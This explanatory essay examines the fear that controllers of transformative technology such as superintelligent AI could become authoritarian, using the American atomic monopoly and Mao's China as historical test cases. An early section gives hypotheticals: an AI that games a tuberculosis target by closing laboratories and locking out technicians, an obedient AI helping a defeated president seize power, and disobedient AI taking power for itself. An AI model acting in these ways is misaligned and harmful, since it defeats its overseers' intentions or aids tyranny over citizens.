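# Who would control transformative technology, and the fear that its governors would be authoritarian

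## The worry, and the terms needed to state it

A transformative technology is one whose effect on society would be at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Steam power and factories took several generations to remake Britain, and no single person or ministry directed them. The worry is about a technology that brings change on that scale within a few years, while one person, company or state, called the controller, decides what to use it for. The technological transition is the years in which the technology appears and spreads. A controller who came out of it much stronger than everyone else could rule over them, perhaps for good. The controller might already be a tyrant, or might become one once nobody could object.

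The atomic bomb raised this worry in 1945. Most people who write about it now are thinking of artificial intelligence (AI), above all superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built superintelligence as of December 2026. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that develop it, and that the best systems finish research tasks that take human experts hours or days. At Anthropic, one of those companies, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

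### Control, motive and obedience

People who discuss the subject often treat three questions as one: who controls the technology, what that controller wants, and whether the technology does what the controller tells it. The answer to any one of these can be bad while the other two are fine.

Imagine an honest, freely elected prime minister who orders an AI system to end a tuberculosis epidemic. The system finds that recorded cases fall fastest when clinics stop testing, so it shuts the laboratories and locks out the technicians who try to reopen them. The right person was in charge and her aim was good, but the AI did something she never intended.

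Now suppose a president who has just lost an election has an AI that follows every order. He asks it which judges and officers would refuse to help him stay in office, then has it freeze their bank accounts and cut off their phones on the same morning. The AI does all this without malfunctioning. Obedient AI, which researchers also call intent-aligned, reliably does what its controller intends, whether the intention is good or bad.

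In another, quieter case, the kindly head of a private laboratory uses an obedient system to run a country's water and power, and does it well. No citizen chose her, and none can dismiss her. When she dies, the system passes to a nephew nobody knows anything about.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) states this distinction more formally. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it separates the "entity" that sets the goals from the "system" the entity uses to reach them. An entity can be one person, or a hierarchy of people who each have their own goals. By this definition, the prime minister has lost control because she can set a goal but cannot achieve it. The president's complete control is itself the problem, so "loss of control" does not describe everything that could go wrong with AI.

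So solving the obedience problem would not solve the problem of motive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list takeover by humans, meaning whoever controls the superintelligence, as a danger separate from misaligned AI. They argue against a view they find common among people who expect superintelligence, which is that AI will solve humanity's other problems if it is aligned (roughly, obedient or well-intentioned) and that humanity will permanently lose power if it is not. Obedience even makes the danger of human takeover worse in one respect, because a disobedient AI would be of little use to a would-be tyrant. That is hardly a reason to want disobedient AI, since it could take power for itself.

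### How large a lead would be enough

A single controller needs a very large lead to dominate all its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper critical of his wider argument, quotes his standard for it as a technological advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination".

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses one of the few available historical precedents when it compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors, and its rivals to the Aztecs. Readers of Bostrom's book had already argued about that example in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group. One of them pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards brought down an empire twice, under Cortés and then under Pizarro, so luck is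 a poor explanation. Others answered that disease was a major cause, and that many local rebels joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo replied some years later that an AI bent on conquest would find local allies too. His point also applies to a human ruler, who need not be stronger than everyone else combined if enough of them decide to join the winning side.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, argues that a technology would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. If AI spread gradually through many economies, as industrial machinery did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that a cyberweapon could wreck a rival's infrastructure and give its owner sweeping advantages, yet leave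 the rival's missiles working. Only what they call a "strategic monopoly" would leave the rival at the mercy of whoever held it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage even against nuclear deterrents. He is quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) as saying that a lead of "mere months" could be enough.

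Nobody knows who is right about deterrence, and the fear of conquest by a foreign controller depends heavily on the answer. The fear of a domestic controller does not depend on it, because a country's missiles do not protect its citizens from their own government.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show how a lead of months could matter so much. Under ordinary exponential growth, where an economy's size at time t is e^t, a country that starts one unit of time ahead stays about 2.7 times as large as its rival forever. If the growth rate itself rises, so that size is e^(t²), the leader's economy is e^(2t+1) times the follower's, which is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. This gap opens even though the follower is on exactly the same path and differs only in having started later.

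The model assumes the acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the 2014 reading group, agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. But he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional if its capabilities changed more slowly.

### Why speed weakens checks

Speed also matters because the people and institutions that might restrain a controller do not get faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In this version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours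 would have been quite different and much riskier.

They acknowledge that if everything sped up equally, history would run faster but turn out the same. The difficulty is that some things stay slow. They compare it to a century of normal technological change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Constitutional checks mostly follow fixed schedules. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. If change came ten times faster than it does now, twenty years' worth would pass between House elections and forty between presidential ones. A serious lawsuit can take years to get through its appeals. Even in an emergency, procedures take a minimum amount of time. The American drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may be why a key meeting on the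 Pfizer COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Rivals are also a check, but they need time to notice what the leader has done and copy it.

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI did all the work of improving AI. The outcome depends on a quantity r, which measures whether growth in AI research labour outruns the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress slows if r is below 1, keeps its pace at 1 and accelerates above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, which is less than a single term of Congress. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

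Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as many academics, explain why those conditions are far from certain. There is little data behind r. Experiments may need more computing power than anyone has, and training a single leading model can take three months or more. Even superhuman AI would have to wait for laboratory results, supply chains and regulators before it changed much outside computers, and the technology might spread quickly enough to keep rivals evenly matched. They still say bluntly of the bad case that existing checks "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

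### What a winner could make permanent

If one controller did get far ahead of everyone else, the result could be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The term is neutral and covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to emerge eventually, and he sees real benefits in a good one, which could stop arms races that separate states cannot stop.

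His case against a bad singleton is that nothing exists outside it to correct it. When one state among many governs itself ruinously, competitors overtake or invade it, some of its people leave, foreign technology gradually enters, and happier countries give reformers an example to cite.

The last term, lock-in, refers to a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become practically impossible to reverse. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) criticizes such definitions because they depend on who is supposed to be able to reverse it. For example, a ruler might create successors who could change the regime but never will because they dislike change. The paper instead defines lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the future is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability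 afterwards.

The two definitions can give different answers. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, considers whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence is created. Either regime might change a great deal over the following centuries, so neither is irreversible in the plain sense, yet which country won could still shape everything that came later. MacAskill concedes that the uncertainty definition is imprecise, since someone has to judge how much uncertainty is "notable". The plain definition is easier to use for judging particular governments, provided one always asks who could reverse the outcome.

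### Two governments as test cases

How frightening this is depends on who controls the technology, and two kinds of government serve as the standard examples. One is a Maoist-style government, in which a single leader heads a single party and runs mass campaigns, and no court, press or election can stop him. The model is Mao Zedong's China, where a campaign to industrialise quickly ended in famine. The label does not describe every later Chinese government. This is a simple test case because nearly everything depends on the leader's judgement, and he can do terrible harm while sincerely wanting his country to prosper.

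The American government is the harder case. It has elections, courts, a legislature and a free press, but also a president who commands the armed forces and a large executive branch. The AI belongs to private firms, whose chief executives are not elected by the public. There are therefore at least two possible controllers, the government and the firms, and each is subject to different checks.

One contributor to the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* gave the usual argument for preferring American control to control by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). American checks and balances might stop someone who tried to use early AI to concentrate power, while Chinese censorship and state media would make the world less likely to hear about reckless decisions or warning signs. The contributor acknowledged that the United States had carried out the Manhattan Project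 in secret, but thought it was too long ago to matter much.

That argument relies on American checks as they exist before the transition. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the transition to put pressure on both kinds of government, and warn that autocracies could become more stable and liberal democracies could become authoritarian. A dictator now needs soldiers and officials, who might desert him, and so does an elected leader who wants to stay in office illegally. Obedient AI that could do those people's work would remove that need.

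"The American government" also needs a date, because writers who trusted or feared it in different years had different people and powers in mind. In 1946 it meant Harry Truman's administration, which alone had the atomic bomb, in a country where much of the South kept Black citizens from voting. In 2004 it meant George W. Bush's administration, which was fighting in Iraq and claimed the power to hold an American citizen as an enemy combatant without a hearing, until the Supreme Court ruled that he must have one. In 2026 it means Donald Trump's administration, and private companies, rather than the government, own the technology in question.

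In any particular case, the worry depends on four questions. The first is who held control. The legal owner may not be the person whose orders people actually followed, and someone whose AI system ignores their instructions does not hold control at all. The second is what the controllers wanted. Their declared aims are some evidence, but what they did once those aims required sacrifice is better evidence. The third is what checked them. A law on paper counts for less than an occasion when someone refused an order, sued, published or outvoted them, and won. The fourth is whether anyone other than the controllers could have undone the result afterwards.

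## The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945–1949

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities in August. It was the only country with atomic bombs for the next four years, and Harry Truman was president throughout.

American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of wartime research, predicted in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, was much more confident. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the period written for its lessons about AI, quotes him in 1948 comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Soviet scientists tested their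 first bomb in August 1949.

### An authority to own the dangerous work

In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons, and called for international control. The next month Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. To prepare an American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They wrote what is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

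In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan, a treaty banning the bomb with inspectors to enforce it. Peaceful atomic energy and bombs need the same ore and much of the same machinery, so inspectors would have to work out what a factory's owners intended. A single plant that separated uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to look for factories that worked on principles they had never heard of. The group doubted that able scientists would take such a dreary job.

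The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority mine and refine uranium and run the plants that could make bomb material. Countries and private firms would keep safer activities, such as research with small reactors. Because only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else caught mining it would have broken the treaty, and nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would be alarmed and could respond by using the plants on their own territory.

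The scheme depended on some technical assumptions. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and the consultants believed it occurred in few enough places to watch. They also thought chemists could "denature" reactor fuel so that it would still produce power but be very hard to use in a bomb. A 1972 committee history for the U.S. Congress reports that denaturing had still not worked in practice 25 years later, and that prospectors had found uranium where nobody expected it in 1946.

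An article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency calls the proposal "an embryo of world government". According to the article, the United States would have surrendered its monopoly in this order: technical knowledge, plants, bomb material, and finally its weapons laboratories and finished bombs. The consultants set no date for the United States to stop making more bombs. They pointed out to American readers that the existing plants would stay on American soil during the transition, so the country would be well placed if the arrangement collapsed.

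Barnard and colleagues regarded this timetable as a matter for diplomats, separate from the design of the system, but the two governments never agreed on it.

### Baruch's changes

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Truman soon regretted the choice. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but changed other parts of the plan.

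Baruch wanted punishment to be certain for any country that broke the agreement. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council, but he insisted that the veto should not protect violators of the atomic agreement. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

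Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought Baruch was wrong to insist on removing the Security Council veto over punishing violators. If the Soviet Union were caught building bombs, other countries would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and they could do that with or without a Security Council vote. This seems right. But Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

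Baruch also weakened the proposal that the authority own mines. Mining executives had lobbied him against it, and he spoke instead of the authority's "dominion" over uranium, a word that left room for private companies.

Baruch promised that the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock once an adequate system of control was working and punishments for violations were in place. American politics made an earlier date difficult. According to minutes in the Department of State files, Baruch told his delegation that two senior senators, Connally and Vandenberg, had been emphatic about proceeding by stages. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so the constitutional checks on Truman's power over the bomb also made it harder for him to give it up.

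### The Soviet plan to destroy the bombs first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft treaty. Signatories would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would pass its own laws against violations within six months. Two committees would study the exchange of scientific information and ways to prevent harmful uses. Gromyko said the veto must stay "in any circumstances", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

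Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. If it had accepted the Soviet proposal, it would have disarmed within three months with no tested way of knowing whether Soviet scientists were building a bomb, while the Soviet army stayed in the middle of Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that American soldiers were going home so quickly that officials saw the bomb as their main counterweight to that army. If the Soviets had broken their promise, the United States might have lost western Europe.

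The American order of steps looked just as bad from Moscow. The Soviet Union would have had to begin by revealing its uranium deposits, and later its laboratories and factories, while the United States went on making bombs. If the Americans then walked out, they would have kept their bombs and gained a list of targets. Wallace told Truman that the Russians had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the game began. Soviet officials also did not expect an international authority to be neutral. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, thought it would really be American.

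Gromyko also made a principled argument. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he said that control made no sense until countries had agreed on its purpose, and that its only proper purpose was to enforce a ban on atomic weapons. He answered the objection that a country might break the ban by saying that the same was true of every treaty. This is a weak reply when the treaty concerns a weapon that can destroy a city without warning. The Americans held that a ban was essential but could work only as part of a full system of control. Gromyko included that statement in a report he cabled to Moscow, now in an archive at the Wilson Center (1946).

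The Soviet position moved a little. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes cables in which Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked permission in November 1946 to propose permanent international inspection. Stalin approved two days later. By December, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote, but he still wanted the ban on atomic weapons to come first and to keep the veto over punishments.

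Probably neither government expected the negotiations to succeed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda. They think better diplomacy would probably have failed too. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival.

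On 30 December 1946, ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing the main American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that Gromyko had again demanded a decision on prohibiting atomic weapons as the first step. Truman, in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan when it reached the Security Council, and talks continued into 1948 without agreement.

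### What the Americans did with the monopoly

While the diplomats argued, Congress was deciding who should control the bomb at home. The War Department backed a bill that gave the armed forces a large role. Most of the younger atomic scientists campaigned against it and largely won. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, created a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission owned the country's bomb material and the plants that made it, and the armed forces could take custody of weapons only if the president ordered it.

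In July 1948, James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to transfer the bombs from the civilian commission to the armed forces. Lilienthal, by then the commission's chairman, opposed the request in person. According to his account of the meeting, held by the National Security Archive (1948), he told Truman that the deciding issues were not technical. Truman left the bombs with the commission.

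The same act made it illegal to share information about atomic weapons with any foreign country, including Britain. British scientists had worked on the wartime project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed that the two countries would keep cooperating after the war, but few members of Congress knew of the agreement when they passed the act. The American government was therefore willing to offer its secrets to a world authority, on conditions, but not to share them with its closest ally. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

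The American arsenal was also much smaller than it looked. According to declassified figures, the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945 and nine by mid-1946, when Baruch was making his offer. Zaidi and Dafoe count 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. The United States had problems assembling and delivering the bombs. The numbers were secret, and serious negotiation risked revealing to Soviet officials how low they were.

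### Restraint or weakness

Several Americans, including the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb, but President Truman did not order an attack. In a 1949 book, the military writer George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a private letter to Truman, Wallace (1946) called a preventive war against the Soviet Union "not only immoral, but stupid". He wrote that American bombers might well destroy the main Russian cities, but the Red Army would then occupy continental Europe, and the United States would have to consider bombing Europe's cities too. He also thought such a war was so contrary to American principles that it would require a dictatorship at home. Truman forced Wallace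 out of the cabinet that September, after Wallace had criticised American policy in public, and Wallace ran against him for president two years later.

American military weakness is enough to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1946 or 1947. Thirteen bombs could not have defeated the country, and American planners had too little intelligence about its scattered atomic sites to know where to drop them. A war would have killed millions of people and probably left much of Europe under Soviet occupation for at least a year.

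After the war, the American government sent most of its army home and built atomic bombs slowly, which a government bent on domination would hardly have done. The public wanted the soldiers back, and politicians who faced elections listened. This is reasonable evidence that Truman and his advisers were not seeking to rule the world, and that voters would have made it hard for them to try.

However, some of this restraint may have come from overconfidence. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many officials were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe think a preventive strike could have become a realistic option if American leaders had been more alarmed and had known where the Soviet plants were. Public support for preventive war grew only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. The Americans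 of the late 1940s did not know that their monopoly was about to end, so they never had to choose between attacking and losing it, and we cannot know what they would have chosen.

### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. In his 1946 essay *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War*, he argued that once several countries had atomic bombs, they would sooner or later fight a war that could end civilisation. He thought only an international government with a monopoly of the worst weapons could prevent this. He wanted the United States and Britain to set up such a government while they still had the advantage and press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war, though he expected Stalin to give in.

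People have long disputed what Russell would have done if Stalin had refused. His defenders say that he recommended a threat as part of a plan for peace, and never an unprovoked attack. But Zaidi and Dafoe quote the recollection of a man who heard him speak and understood him to say that America must launch a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. In a private letter of 1948, Russell accepted that a war would ruin western Europe but still thought it worth fighting. He later denied having held such views, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had favoured threatening war, and that anyone who makes such a threat must be ready to carry it out.

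That admission removes most of the difference between the two readings. Someone who means a threat has decided to attack if the other side refuses, and the moral question is how likely refusal was. Russell probably underestimated that likelihood. Stalin did not seem much afraid of the bomb and trusted in his larger army, and Russell could not have known how few bombs the United States had to back up the ultimatum he wanted.

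His prediction has not come true so far, since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. That does not prove he overrated the danger, because a serious risk does not always lead to disaster.

### A weapon that could not govern

If the ultimatum had worked, the Americans and their allies would have had to keep the Soviet Union disarmed for decades, which would have meant searching its factories and watching its scientists. The bomb could destroy Moscow, but reading letters, finding hidden laboratories and replacing Soviet officials who refused to cooperate would have required a very large number of willing people. The bomb also gave the Americans less bargaining power than they had hoped. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, took up international control in late 1945 after finding that the monopoly was not winning him concessions from the Soviets.

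The atomic monopoly gave Truman no new power over Americans either. His party lost both houses of Congress in November 1946, while he had authority over the only atomic bombs in the world. American checks and balances survived the monopoly, but it hardly tested them, because a president who wanted to arrest his opponents would still have needed police to carry out the arrests.

The American monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. The basic physics was public. In August 1945 the American government published a technical account of the project, partly to define what scientists could discuss, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, also passed secrets to the Soviets. Four years was too short for the Americans to turn a small stock of bombs into lasting control. An arms race followed, and by 1959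 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. China tested its own bomb in 1964.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several other differences between AI and the bomb. Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies are developing most AI. Uranium and test explosions are easier to monitor than software, which is a problem for any international AI body modeled on the 1946 plan. But AI research is more open and spread among more countries, so a monopoly should be harder to keep.

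For a would-be ruler, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how much power a larger lead brings. Once a country can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, more warheads add little to its power. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI.

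## Mao's government and forced technological change, 1958–1967

By 1958, Mao Zedong had a great deal of power over how people in China lived and worked, far more than the atomic bomb had given Truman over anyone. He used it to try to industrialize the country within a few years, at a time when about 80% of its people worked in agriculture. His campaign, the Great Leap Forward, moved them into large collective farms, set many of them to making steel, and ended in the deadliest famine on record. The same government tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later, moving from one to the other faster than any other country had.

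### Steel targets and backyard furnaces

In August 1958 the party's leaders met at the resort of Beidaihe and called for 10.7 million tons of steel that year, about twice the output of 1957. China did not have enough steelworks for this, so officials had villagers build small blast furnaces in fields and yards. People fed the furnaces whatever metal they had, including cooking pots and tools. Some districts with a tradition of metalworking made usable iron, but most furnaces produced unusable pig iron, and tending them kept people from bringing in the harvest.

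### False harvests

The government had also made itself the only source of food. It banned private grain stores and markets, fed peasants in communal kitchens, and stopped them from moving to places with more to eat. After each autumn harvest it took grain for the cities, export and reserves. If it took too much, the villagers could not buy more.

Beijing set a grain quota for each province. The provincial party secretary divided it among his prefectures, and each prefecture divided its share among its counties. Officials who wanted promotion had good reason to promise a record harvest. Wu Zhipu, the party secretary of Henan, claimed about 60% more grain for 1958 than villagers had harvested, and the government then expected its share of the claimed harvest, including the grain that did not exist.

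Village leaders also often under-reported the harvest, to help their neighbours or to keep some grain for themselves, and the government ran harsh campaigns against hiding grain. So when a village truthfully reported an empty granary, higher officials had a reason not to believe it.

Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, warned of the danger at a meeting of party leaders at Lushan in July 1959, the only senior leader known to have done so. Mao took the criticism as an attack on himself, dismissed Peng, and started a campaign in which the party purged or punished more than three million of its members. After that, county officials with bad harvests to report knew that even a marshal of the army had been dismissed for speaking honestly.

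The 1959 harvest fell by about 15% per person, and the government took a larger share than the year before. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960. The government began to respond systematically only that summer, and in 1961 it finally sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves.

Nobody knows how many people died in the Great Leap Forward. Ansley Coale estimated 16.5 million in 1981, Judith Banister 30 million in 1987, and Frank Dikötter 45 million in 2010. Researchers have to guess how many deaths went unrecorded and how many people would have died in those years anyway.

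### Why the best farmland starved

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate how much food the countryside had left after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest. In the 19 provinces they studied, which held 77% of China's population, about 2,329 calories remained per person per day. They estimate that 804 would have kept people alive, averaged over adults, children and the old, and that 1,871 would have been enough for heavy labour and healthy children. The countryside as a whole had enough food, so for people to have starved, some places must have had far less than others.

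Officials had falsified many of the harvest figures, so Meng and colleagues estimated each province's harvest from its weather, land and rural population. They also used the 1990 census to count the survivors born in each year in 511 counties, because a severe famine leaves few survivors among babies and young children. Among both provinces and counties, the places best suited to growing food suffered most, but only during the famine.

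Their explanation is that the government fixed its quotas in advance and could not change them when the harvest failed. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so a quota depended on what a place had produced two or more years earlier. Productive places also had to give up a larger share.

An example from the paper shows how this could starve the better farmers. Two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of grain. The better region normally harvests 250 tons and the poorer one 170. The government allows for an occasional bad year and sets quotas of 106 tons and 29 tons. Then a bad year cuts both harvests by a fifth, to 200 and 136 tons, and the government collects its quotas anyway. The better region has 94 tons left, 6 fewer than it needs. The poorer region has 107, and the city gets the other 135. People in the better region go hungry even though the total harvest is 336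 tons and only 300 are needed.

Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism explains 32% to 43% of the famine deaths. They cite an estimate by James Kung and Shuo Chen that the political radicalism of provincial leaders explains about 16%. These are rough numbers. Meng and colleagues had to infer the quotas from earlier harvests, and their sample leaves out Sichuan and Guizhou, where the famine was among the worst.

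Still, the finding weakens the government's excuse at the time that local officials had misled it with inflated reports. Accurate reports would have made the famine smaller, but because the government collected fixed quotas, it would have taken too much grain in 1959 anyway. Somebody needed the power to stop the collection once people began to starve, and Peng, who had tried before the harvest, had been dismissed.

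### The physicists

Mao's government at first distrusted its nuclear scientists but came to treat them quite differently. Many had trained in the West, and Mao considered them members of a hostile class. Wang (2010), in *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*, describes how party branches humiliated scientists in the early 1950s and forced some to confess to crimes they had not committed. Mao softened because he wanted nuclear weapons. In January 1956, leaders of the Academy of Sciences came to report on the state of their subjects and were surprised to find Mao in the audience, along with more than 1,300 officials.

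The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to supply China with a prototype atomic bomb, then went back on the agreement in June 1959. According to Zhao's *The Bomb is Back* (2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was alarmed that Mao seemed willing to accept a nuclear war that killed half of humanity if socialism won. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) thinks the Chinese programme would probably have done worse if it had kept relying on Soviet help.

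The scientists worked under the same kind of pressure as the grain officials. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) recounts that the minister in charge told Premier Zhou Enlai in November 1964 that a hydrogen bomb would take three to five years. Zhou said five years was too long, and Mao thought even three was too slow. The ministry set a 1968 target for a warhead weighing about one ton with the force of a million tons of TNT.

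The scientists then worked for five months and produced only rejected designs. They reported this, and in July 1965 their superiors relaxed the weight limit and split the task into two steps. Nobody in the grain system had been able to get a target changed this way.

That autumn about 50 researchers gathered around a computer in Shanghai. When a programmer, Liu Yuqin, got a result of three megatons, everyone cheered. Yu Min, the physicist leading the work, checked it with two colleagues and found that Liu had entered the wrong mass for the fuel. An official in Henan would have sent such a number to Beijing unchecked. The mistake was still useful because it suggested that the fuel had to be much denser, and within weeks Yu had worked out how to compress it with the energy of an atomic explosion. China tested the principle on 28 December 1966, and on 17 June 1967 it dropped a 3.3-megaton hydrogen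 bomb over its desert test site at Lop Nur.

### How the government protected them

Several things made this honesty possible. A committee of Zhou, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers oversaw the programme from 1962 and could get it what it needed. Researchers had permission to borrow every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945, which ordinary people could not read, to search for clues. Zhao reports that nuclear staff earned several times as much as other physicists and could get rationed luxuries such as Maotai liquor. Generous funding continued throughout the famine.

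In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, in which young Red Guards attacked officials, teachers and anyone else they suspected of disloyalty. *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki, 2015) describes how Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge of the nuclear programme, asked Zhou for an order to keep wall posters, mass protests and public denunciations out of the nuclear complex. Red Guards were seizing trains all over China, and the managers of the warhead plant telephoned Zhou because they feared losing the one that would carry warheads to a test. Yu Min later said that a quick decision in December 1965 to adopt his design had kept the upheaval from delaying the hydrogen bomb.

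The scientists also had the advantage that a bomb has to explode in front of instruments. If anyone lied about a design, the people he had lied to would find out at the test site, whereas the first people to learn that a harvest report was false were villagers who could do nothing about it.

Their protection lasted only as long as the leaders chose to provide it. Zhao writes that between 1969 and 1971 about 80% of the managers in the nuclear research and production plants, and about 90% of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians, were politically persecuted. Wu Jilin, the director of the main base, was among those who died.

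A Maoist-style government could master a very difficult technology, but it was much worse at using it responsibly. In October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated parts of China. At the meeting that approved the test, Zhou had admitted that a failure would be a crime against the Chinese people. According to Kulacki, the leaders feared attack by both superpowers, needed to show that they had a usable weapon, and could not test it over the open ocean as the Americans had done. This is a serious argument, but the leaders never put it to the people under the flight path, and no one warned the soldiers who supported the test site about radiation.

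### The dictator's information problem

People who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear, so he knows less as their fear grows. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called a version of this problem the dictator's dilemma. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) models mathematically how information becomes distorted on its way up to an autocrat.

Mao had not wanted a famine. In 1957 he warned party members not to repeat what he saw as Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain and turning the peasants against the government. Two years later his own officials did the same on a larger scale. Mao failed to prevent this partly because he had bad figures and partly because he refused to believe Peng Dehuai's accurate criticisms.

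AI might well have helped make harvest figures more accurate, since a system that estimated harvests from satellite images would not have relied on county officials' reports. The famine research suggests that this could work, because the weather, land and population data that Meng and colleagues used accounted for 93% of the variation in grain production. But they did their work decades later, and a forecast based on such data could have missed that farmers had left the fields to make steel, so images of unharvested crops would have been more useful.

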